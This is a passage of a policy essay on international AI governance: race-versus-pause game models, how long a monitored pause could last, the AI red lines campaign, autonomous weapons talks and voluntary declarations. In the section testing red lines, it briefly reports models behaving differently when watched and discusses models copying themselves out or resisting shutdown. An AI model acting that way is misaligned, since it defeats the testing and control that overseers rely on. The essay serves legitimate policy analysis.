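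In Roussel and colleagues' model, fear of catastrophe can do more to produce restraint. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas make mutual restraint stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is about nine times as bad, each state holds back even when its rival races. When one state is ahead, the other must fear catastrophe more before it will hold back, so the leader may pause while the follower keeps going. A joint pause preserves the lead, so it resembles the freeze that suits the leading state.

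Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that risk matters but also question how much the winner of a race would gain. A rival could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and the winner might lose control of the model. In the worked game, if the payoff from racing alone were only 4, a 5% risk would be enough to make restraint stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the premise used to justify racing, that advanced AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also implies that a race would make war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

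Developers can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can do this and that face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and "pacing" (slowing down until safety catches up) are stable, and at high levels only pacing is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

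### How long a pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how long two rival countries would keep to a pause. In its scenario, one country leads by six months, and the other initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to copy and would need 12 months to catch up. The two countries agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. Both pay for monitoring, and a country that catches the other cheating in time restarts its own programme.

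During the pause, both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity therefore doubles every year. A follower that started to cheat a year into the pause would have far more computing power than on the first day, so it would reach the leader's level in 8.6 months instead of 12. The gap in capability would be the same as before, but the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

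Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats can therefore gain 0.7, but loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the chance that high requires more intensive monitoring, which is a greater burden. Neither country will accept a burden above 1.5, which is what it gains from a pause compared with a race.

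| Months into the pause | Time the follower would need to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | Worth paying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer agree to continue. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when the remaining pause would be too short for a country that cheated to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could never begin.

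If the leader took two months to restart after discovering a violation, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If both countries also promised to do the same amount of safety research, and could check this, cooperation would last until month 25.5. More evenly matched rivals would have less time. A follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too quick for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

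These are scenario figures, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for a real treaty. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and took several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The costs also leave out the danger of exposing secrets to a rival. The basic mechanism is more convincing than the dates, because the time to respond shrank in every variation Gan tried where there was any time to begin with. Negotiators could allow for this shrinkage by limiting the growth of compute during a pause or by making inspections stricter each year.

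Gan's results also depend on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In a milder scenario, with a 28% chance, the pause is worth so much less that cooperation lasts about three days at the original monitoring cost. In a harsher scenario, with an 80% chance, the leader at first fears a race too much to restart one in response to cheating. Its threat to do so becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

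### Whether leaders and experts believe in the danger

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, write that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI but that neither is ready to slow down. In the worked game, two governments that fully believe in a 10% risk will still race if each expects the other to, so Washington's and Beijing's behaviour doesn't show whether they believe in the danger or which game they think they are in. A concession that made sense only if a government were afraid, such as letting its rival's inspectors into a data centre, would be better evidence. Neither has publicly offered this.

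Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to the 2023 warnings signed by AI researchers and company heads, President Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and US policy has since moved the other way. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

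Company leaders have been more outspoken. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several other American developers soon supported the call, though a slowdown could also protect their own lead.

Experts disagree about the size of the risk by enough to change the result of the worked game. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extreme disaster, while median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%. If a government takes these estimates at face value and keeps the game's other numbers, restraint can be stable at a risk of 10% or more, but racing is always the better choice at 5%.

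A government may not need to settle this disagreement, because the severity of a catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If the loss from a catastrophe were set at 1,000 instead of 100, restraint would be stable at any risk above 0.8%. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than falling behind China or the United States can therefore favour restraint even if they think extinction is quite unlikely.

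But Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation requires the two governments to share an assessment of the risks and each to have some way of confirming that the other holds it. The UN's scientific panel could help them reach a shared assessment, though a government may distrust a frightening report that its rival welcomes.

### Whether a disaster has to come first

Baker and colleagues call the comparison between AI and nuclear war "debated" and suggest three things that might create a consensus: a terrorist attack that used AI, a near miss, or clear experimental evidence of a severe threat. The first two have precedents. For example, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all states to act against terrorist financing.

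The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended without a nuclear explosion. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and joined Britain in a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Neither gave up its weapons, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than two decades.

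A near miss can be enough to produce an agreement, at least on things both sides can check. But by the time of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what a nuclear weapon would do to a city. A near miss with AI might be much harder to interpret. If a model copied itself to outside computers and engineers shut it down, one government might see this as an escape and another might see it as a software fault. Waiting for a disaster would be a poor plan, since people might not get a second chance if a model really escaped.

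Governments acted to protect the ozone layer before most of the expected harm had occurred. In 1974 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, suggested that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, largely on the basis of theory. European governments thought the science too speculative, and international talks made no progress for years. In 1985 researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. States signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and emissions of the chemicals it controls have since fallen by more than 95%.

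*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) explains this success mainly by American self-interest. Government economists estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and found that preventing them was worth far more than the controls would cost. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits as it made progress on substitutes. The United States would have gained by cutting its emissions even if no other country had followed, so it did not need to trust others to do the same. In the worked game, a player would gain by holding back while the other raced only if a second racer added more than ten percentage points to the risk.

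The same reasoning led to the opposite result on climate change. Prominent studies suggested that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States much more than it would gain, and the country stayed out.

### Larger benefits and a less visible danger

One objection to using the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI is that AI is much more valuable than CFCs and its dangers are harder to see. Giving up spray cans was a small inconvenience, whereas Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17–26 trillion a year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success partly to clear scientific agreement and the availability of alternatives. There is no such agreement about AI, and the alternative of using narrower models would provide only some of what a more powerful general model could do. People can easily imagine skin cancer, and scientists could measure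 the ozone hole, but they have no instrument for measuring how close a model is to escaping human control.

The benefits of advanced AI give countries less reason to race than their size suggests, because what matters is how much more a country gets by coming first. If an American model discovers a cancer drug, Chinese patients will probably get it too. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 90 to its rival. Only the difference of 10 is a reason to race. Restraint would also delay most of the benefits rather than forfeit them, although for some patients a delay would be as bad as never getting the treatment. This argument is weakest for military power, because a country can't share it with a rival without losing its advantage.

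The point about visibility is harder to answer. The United States acted on a theory about ozone when doing so was cheap, but Britain, whose chemical industry had more to lose, insisted on stronger evidence. Limits on frontier AI would be expensive for both leading powers, so they will probably want strong evidence too. Experiments could provide some of that evidence without an accident, especially if American and Chinese scientists could each repeat them and see the same dangerous behaviour.

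## From a weapons ban to AI red lines

Many people who want limits on AI ask governments to agree on red lines before a disaster happens, without waiting for the United States and China to agree on how likely one is. Their request is much like that of the campaigners who had asked governments to ban autonomous weapons.

A red line marks something that nobody may do, whatever precautions they take. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If states had made that ability a red line, the developer could not let anyone use the model while it had the ability. If they had made it a threshold instead, the developer could release the model after adding safeguards, which might include filtering requests, guarding the model's files more closely and informing a regulator. Under a pause, all developers would stop training stronger models for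 a fixed period or until they met some condition, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the existing ones.

People often say "red line" when they mean a threshold. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set out the levels of risk they would consider intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) describes company policies of this kind as red lines already in operation. But a policy that lets a company go ahead once it judges its own safeguards adequate sets a threshold rather than a red line.

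### The strategy of the weapons campaign

Stop Killer Robots started in 2013 and borrowed heavily from the campaigns behind the Ottawa and Oslo treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Its demand was simple: no machine should decide to kill a person. Campaign groups supplied research, legal arguments and publicity. Smaller states such as Austria, most of which had few autonomous weapons to give up, put forward resolutions.

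The campaigners also wanted to make the weapons shameful. Stigma can restrain even governments that never sign a treaty, if allies, banks and engineers become reluctant to be involved. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of amputees, but autonomous weapons were not known to have hurt anyone in 2013, so people had to imagine the victims. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill students and politicians. The institute still calls the weapons "slaughterbots".

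The campaign also had a deadline, because Guterres had asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. Canada's deadline for the landmine treaty had worked, but Canada could hold a signing conference with whichever states chose to attend. Guterres had no vote in the CCW, where any member could prevent agreement by the deadline. When it became clear that the CCW had missed it, Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026).

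### Why two tiers replaced a total ban

By then most treaty supporters had stopped asking for a total ban. In 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting only two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It proposed limits for the rest. Under this version of the two-tier approach, a drone that hunts soldiers by their appearance would be illegal. A Harpy could still attack radars, but its users would have to restrict where and for how long it searched. Ships could keep using Phalanx guns against missiles.

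A total ban would have outlawed the Phalanx too, which few governments would accept. Autonomous weapons also lack the features that made earlier bans straightforward. Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, points out that they cause no characteristic injury that is unlawful in itself and are not an inherently unlawful class like chemical weapons. However, she found that states have based past prohibitions on more than a weapon's physical form, including how it functions, its effects and how people use it. Negotiators could therefore ban particular autonomous functions, such as those that leave the user without enough control over the choice of target. The second tier could spell out what humanitarian law requires for the rest, as the CCW's mine rules do by requiring armies to mark and fence minefields.

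The two-tier approach has more support than a total ban would have had, but it is harder to campaign for. "Ban killer robots" is a clear demand, whereas "ban some and regulate others" makes it easier for governments to move the weapons they want into the second tier. Bruun notes that the CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons states had no interest in, and the first tier could likewise shrink to mostly unwanted weapons.

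Rules on AI can have the same structure. The EU's AI Act bans a few practices outright and imposes duties on other high-risk uses.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call appeared in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. Its main organisers are CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, and neither did any government.

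The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. That left 15 months, whereas the chemical weapons treaty had taken more than a decade to negotiate. The organisers themselves aimed only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement launching them, by the same date.

The Global Call gives ten examples of possible lines. Six concern uses of AI: nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, harm to children, and manipulation of whole populations. The other four concern what AI systems can do: carry out major cyberattacks, help build weapons of mass destruction, copy or improve themselves without permission, and keep running when people need to stop them. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular line and leaves the definitions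 to scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it also left governments with no specific text to accept or reject, whereas the landmine campaign made a single demand about one type of weapon.

The example red line on autonomous weapons would require "meaningful human control", the phrase that the United States refused to accept in Geneva. Including this red line ties the other nine red lines to a dispute that is already going badly.

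The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months, and the same six kinds of danger came up at each. But it is harder to agree on where to draw a red line than on which dangers exist. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes the London session of December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed manipulation, among other topics. They found it hard to define "material" manipulation or to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm.

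Governments have since moved closer to the campaign's aims without adopting any red lines. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). Later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). But President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

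Six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The declaration contained no shared limits on risk. CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

In early December, with less than a month left, governments had still not opened negotiations on red lines. Guterres had already set a new deadline on 23 November, two days after the weapons conference ended, when he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (ABC News), so someone else will have to hold states to that deadline.

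### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Other campaigners have chosen a single demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that would enforce such a ban by limiting training compute.

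This demand is simple enough to be a slogan, like the one against killer robots. The statement's "prohibition" would be a pause with no end date, because its signatories would allow superintelligence once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it.

The Global Call's organisers have moved in the same direction. In 2025 they defined red lines as things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". In September 2026, the *Statement on RSI 2026*, from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, "until it can be done safely".

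### Testing three of the lines

A red line is more likely to hold if it is clear, few people want to cross it, others can see a breach, and the public would condemn a breach before anyone is hurt. The table applies these tests to three of the proposed lines.

| What the line forbids | Is it clear? | Who wants to cross it? | Can others see a breach? | Can it be stigmatised in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
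| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Yes for the final order, less so for the advice behind it | Hardly anyone | No | Yes |
| AI that can copy or improve itself without permission | Copying: mostly. Improvement: no | Copying: a few criminals. Improvement: leading developers | Sometimes, in tests | Copying: yes. Improvement: doubtful |
| AI that people can't shut down | Only while the developer holds every copy | Nobody, though many want things that lead to it | Partly, through drills | Yes |

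**Nuclear launch.** Of the proposed red lines, this one does best. It is easy to require that a person give the final order, as the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024, but harder to specify how much software may shape the decision. If a warning system reports an attack with 95% confidence and recommends a response, a president with ten minutes to decide may do little more than agree. The Global Call would also keep AI out of "critical command-and-control decisions", but negotiators would have to define those.

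Leaders rarely want a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The main exception is a government that fears a first strike will kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders after such a strike, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve them. Outsiders couldn't see a breach of an agreement to keep humans in control, because nuclear command systems are among a state's best-kept secrets, but this matters less when states have so little to gain from cheating. The idea of a machine starting a nuclear war also frightens people even though it has had no victims, and filmmakers have used it since the 1960s.

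**Self-replication.** The proposed red line covers both models that copy themselves and models merely "capable" of doing so. Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when demand rises, so a rule against copying has to depend on whether a person authorised it. The ban on capability, read literally, might cover any model that is good at operating computers. A narrower rule could forbid developers to run a model anywhere it could copy itself to outside machines.

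Testers can check for unauthorised copying by giving a model the opportunity inside a sealed network. A clean result is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects that people are watching, which researchers have already observed, according to The Future Society. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024, would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show by experiment or mathematical proof that their models will not cross the lines. Inspectors would then not have to find breaches themselves, but nobody yet knows how to prove this for a frontier model.

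Self-improvement is a much weaker candidate for a red line. Participants at the London session noted that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any cut-off would look arbitrary. They also expected governments and companies to invoke national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. Developers have a strong reason to continue, and the process is hard to stigmatise because it gives customers a better product every few months.

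**Shutdown.** Hardly anyone would defend a machine that people can't turn off, and the companies that signed in Paris promised shutdown mechanisms. A developer can stop a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it has published the model's files for anyone to download, nobody can shut down every copy. A red line that covered those copies would ban the open release of models, which companies in China, Europe and the United States practise and many governments encourage, while one that exempted them would leave out many of the systems that are hardest to stop.

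Inspectors could order a shutdown drill and time it. The drill would show whether the equipment worked, but not whether it would stop a model that was trying to avoid shutdown.

The results fit Bruun's observation about the CCW, because the line that does best on the tests forbids something hardly anyone wants to do. Such a line would change little today, but it could still be useful if the temptation grows as AI becomes more reliable and warning times get shorter. A limit on self-improvement would have a much larger effect, but it fails most of the tests.

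### Limits that are meant to end

States usually ban weapons permanently. The treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines all have unlimited duration, because nobody expects these weapons to become acceptable. Most proposed limits on AI development would last only until people learned to build AI safely. This makes stigma harder to use, since it is awkward for campaigners to call a technology abhorrent when they hope to welcome it later.

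A temporary limit also needs a rule for ending it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for such rules in major treaties on arms and the environment. Some expire on a fixed date, and most let a member withdraw, but none specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state usually can't withdraw from it under the general law of treaties.

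Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute and compares several conditions for raising the cap. The table gives ratings of how well each condition tracks the real danger and how easily governments could tell that someone had met it.

| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race on the day it ends |
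| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | A quiet period under the cap says little about life without it |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | It would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed how to measure it |

The last condition is the most attractive, but it is hard to write a test for. Finke describes an experiment in which Zou and colleagues (2025) had testers spend 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

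Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A government could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

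The notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would learn of the danger in time to respond. But the clause would also help a government that wanted to defect, which could give notice in January, start a three-month training run in May and have its model in August.

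The recommendation has a larger problem when governments disagree. If the cap ends unless they agree to extend it, a country that wants to resume the race can simply refuse, much as Russia could wait for the old mandate to run out in Geneva. If the cap continued by default, cautious governments would have the advantage, but the leading powers would be less willing to join. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of members might be enough to start the next phase. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to use a veto, would probably both insist on belonging to that group, which would give them the veto again.

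Five years is also a long time for rivals to trust each other. In Gan's scenario, the incentive to keep to a pause disappeared after 19 months, although a cap that let developers continue improving their algorithms might be easier to accept.

### Whether a failed campaign does harm

One argument against red lines is that failed prohibition campaigns make later ones less credible. Governments have just let the 2026 deadline for autonomous weapons pass with few consequences for themselves, and the Global Call's deadline is about to pass in the same way. An official who has watched both may not take a third deadline seriously. The two campaigns also share supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, so opponents can easily present the red lines campaign as a repeat of the weapons campaign.

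Campaigners reply that a failed campaign can still build a norm, a shared sense that decent governments do not do certain things. There is some historical support for this. The European powers promised in 1899 not to use shells that spread poison gas, then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. States still banned its use again in 1925 and banned the weapons themselves in the 1990s. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, yet in the 25 years after 1998 North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device.

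The evidence of a norm against autonomous weapons is weaker. The Global Call notes that over a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, so the idea has some support among people who build AI. But the Pentagon found another supplier on the day it blacklisted Anthropic. According to ABC News, activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike by themselves had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widely used. Their limited use could reflect shame, but unreliable technology would explain it equally well.

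The test ban also had an advantage that most AI red lines lack. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion on the other side of the world, so a government that tests a bomb knows that everyone will find out. No instrument can detect from a distance how a drone's software selects targets or whether a model is helping to design its successor. A norm that people can break in secret is much weaker, and a failed campaign for one probably has less lasting effect. Campaigners for AI limits could reduce the damage from failure by starting with narrow demands that governments might meet, such as a promise from every nuclear-armed state to leave launch decisions to humans.

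## Political declarations and voluntary commitments

Governments could use a political declaration, rather than a treaty, to promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans. They have made many promises about AI this way since 2023. Lawyers call written commitments with no legal force "soft law". Governments can agree on soft law quickly because no parliament has to ratify it.

Some people see soft law as a step towards binding rules, because governments can try out a rule while the stakes are low, get used to it, and later write it into a treaty. This happened with trade in dangerous chemicals. From 1989 governments followed a voluntary procedure that let countries refuse imports of certain pesticides and industrial chemicals, and in 1998 they made the procedure binding in the Rotterdam Convention.

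Others see soft law as a substitute for binding rules, because a government that has signed a declaration can tell voters it has dealt with the problem. In 1992, governments that could not agree on a treaty to protect forests adopted a statement of principles instead, and more than thirty years later there is still no global forest treaty. The principles may have reduced the pressure for a treaty, but they may also have been all that was possible once enough governments had refused one.

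What happens after the signing is better evidence of whether soft law is a step toward binding law or a substitute for it. If it is a step, later texts would be more specific, signatories would do what they promised, and lawmakers would start copying the wording. If it is a substitute, the texts would stay vague, nobody would check compliance, and governments would cite the texts as a reason not to legislate.

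### The American declaration on military AI

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. It covers much more than weapons. In a commentary of the same name, Pentagon advisers Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that it also applies to software for intelligence, payroll and promotions.

Under the declaration's ten measures, armed forces should, for example, review the legality of their AI systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the ones with serious consequences, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the measures bans anything. Six use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", as in "appropriate care" and "appropriate safeguards", and each government decides for itself what that means.

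Checking compliance is also left to each government. One measure calls for systems that a country's "relevant defense personnel" can audit, and Steene and Jenks say it was not meant to let outsiders audit them. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done to implement the measures.

The United States gave up little by endorsing its own declaration. Steene, who helped develop it, and Jenks trace its measure on bias to an existing Pentagon principle, and they cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example of senior oversight. The declaration could still have been useful if it had spread these practices to armies that lacked them.

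The number of states endorsing the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy rose from 32 in November 2023 to 54 in March 2024, when the State Department hosted their first full meeting and they planned three working groups (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the states that had not joined (The Blaze, *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*). The process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025 (Just Security, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*). The new administration would have had to give formal notice to leave a treaty, but it could end this process simply by not holding more meetings.

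### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies, academics and campaign groups also attend. Each summit has produced a non-binding document for governments to endorse.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
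| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The first two figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* put the 2023 total above 60. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending the 2026 summit signed there. The later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes ten more, but support fell by any of these counts.

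China refused to endorse the 2024 text mainly because it called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. President Xi affirmed much the same principle when he met President Biden two months later, so China may have objected more to the setting than to the principle. China also didn't endorse the 2026 text, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

REAIM (2026), which was supposed to turn principles into practice, invites governments and others to keep audit trails, review new weapons for legality, and consider naming a senior official responsible for military AI. It also suggests that testers anticipate advances that could outpace their methods, including artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. These suggestions are more concrete than a statement of values, but all of them are voluntary. Governments would share information about their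 policies only "where consistent with national security".

An independent commission had prepared recommendations for the summit. RSIS found that the final text left out three of the five main ones: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. The 2026 text went further than earlier ones on procedure but omitted these three proposals, which would have created obligations or institutions.

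Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute the drop in support mainly to politics. Governments that were unsure of their relations with Washington hesitated to sign statements that the United States or China might oppose. The document's more practical content may also have deterred some, since responsible AI in general is easier to endorse than specific measures such as audit trails.

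The American withdrawal went beyond REAIM. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, warning of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution only scheduled an informal meeting, which took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia opposed any binding measures and that the participants agreed on little more than further talks.

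Yet in the autonomous weapons talks, the United States has asked for five more years of work on a non-binding text. It seems willing to discuss non-binding agreements in a forum where it has a veto, but not to endorse texts drafted under others' leadership.

### Whether the military declarations replaced a treaty

The American record fits quite well with the idea that the declaration was a substitute for a treaty. The Biden administration promoted its declaration while opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons. But if the declaration's main purpose was to prevent a treaty, it is odd that the Trump administration, which also opposes one, let the declaration lapse. Perhaps it saw no need for an alternative when it could block the treaty in Geneva.

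Endorsing soft law evidently didn't stop other governments from wanting something stronger on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on these weapons. Of the 45 states that endorsed the 2026 REAIM document, 22 are on that list, including Austria, Germany and Pakistan. Not all 22 had committed themselves to a binding treaty, however.

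Bruun and colleagues also report that some contributors raised a different worry with the UN Secretary-General, that initiatives outside the UN could split the debate and undermine talks that include everyone. This has not obviously happened with REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea took its ideas to the General Assembly themselves.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The summits on civilian AI began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, with a declaration about the risks of the most capable models. They came closest to a shared limit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union agreed there to work together on identifying the levels of capability at which models could pose severe risks.

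The emphasis then moved away from safety. The United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President J.D. Vance argued for talking about opportunity rather than safety. A year later, the New Delhi declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk described as close to the Trump administration's position. The texts became less demanding between 2023 and 2026, the opposite of what we would expect if soft law were leading towards binding rules on AI.

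In June 2026 the United States organised a declaration in which nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration was part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. It is the clearest case of soft law as a substitute for binding rules, because its text expresses a preference for light regulation.

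The most specific promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, describing which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. The strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the company's own thresholds.

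| Commitment | Who commits | How specific is it? | Who checks? | What happened to participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration (military) | 54 states in 2024 | Ten general measures | Each state's own defence staff | Grew for a year, then the process stopped |
| REAIM documents (military) | 45 states in 2026 | Practical suggestions, all optional | Nobody | Fell after 2024; the United States and China left |
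| AI summit declarations (civilian) | States | Mostly shared aims | Nobody | The United States refused the Paris text |
| Seoul commitments (civilian) | 20 companies | A published document, with a deadline and a promise to stop | Outside researchers, using what companies publish | Rose from 16 to 20, but some never published |

The important difference, shown in the third column, is whether outsiders can check compliance. Anyone can look on a company's website to see whether it has published a framework, but no outsider can tell whether an army has taken appropriate care.

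### How far the companies kept their promises

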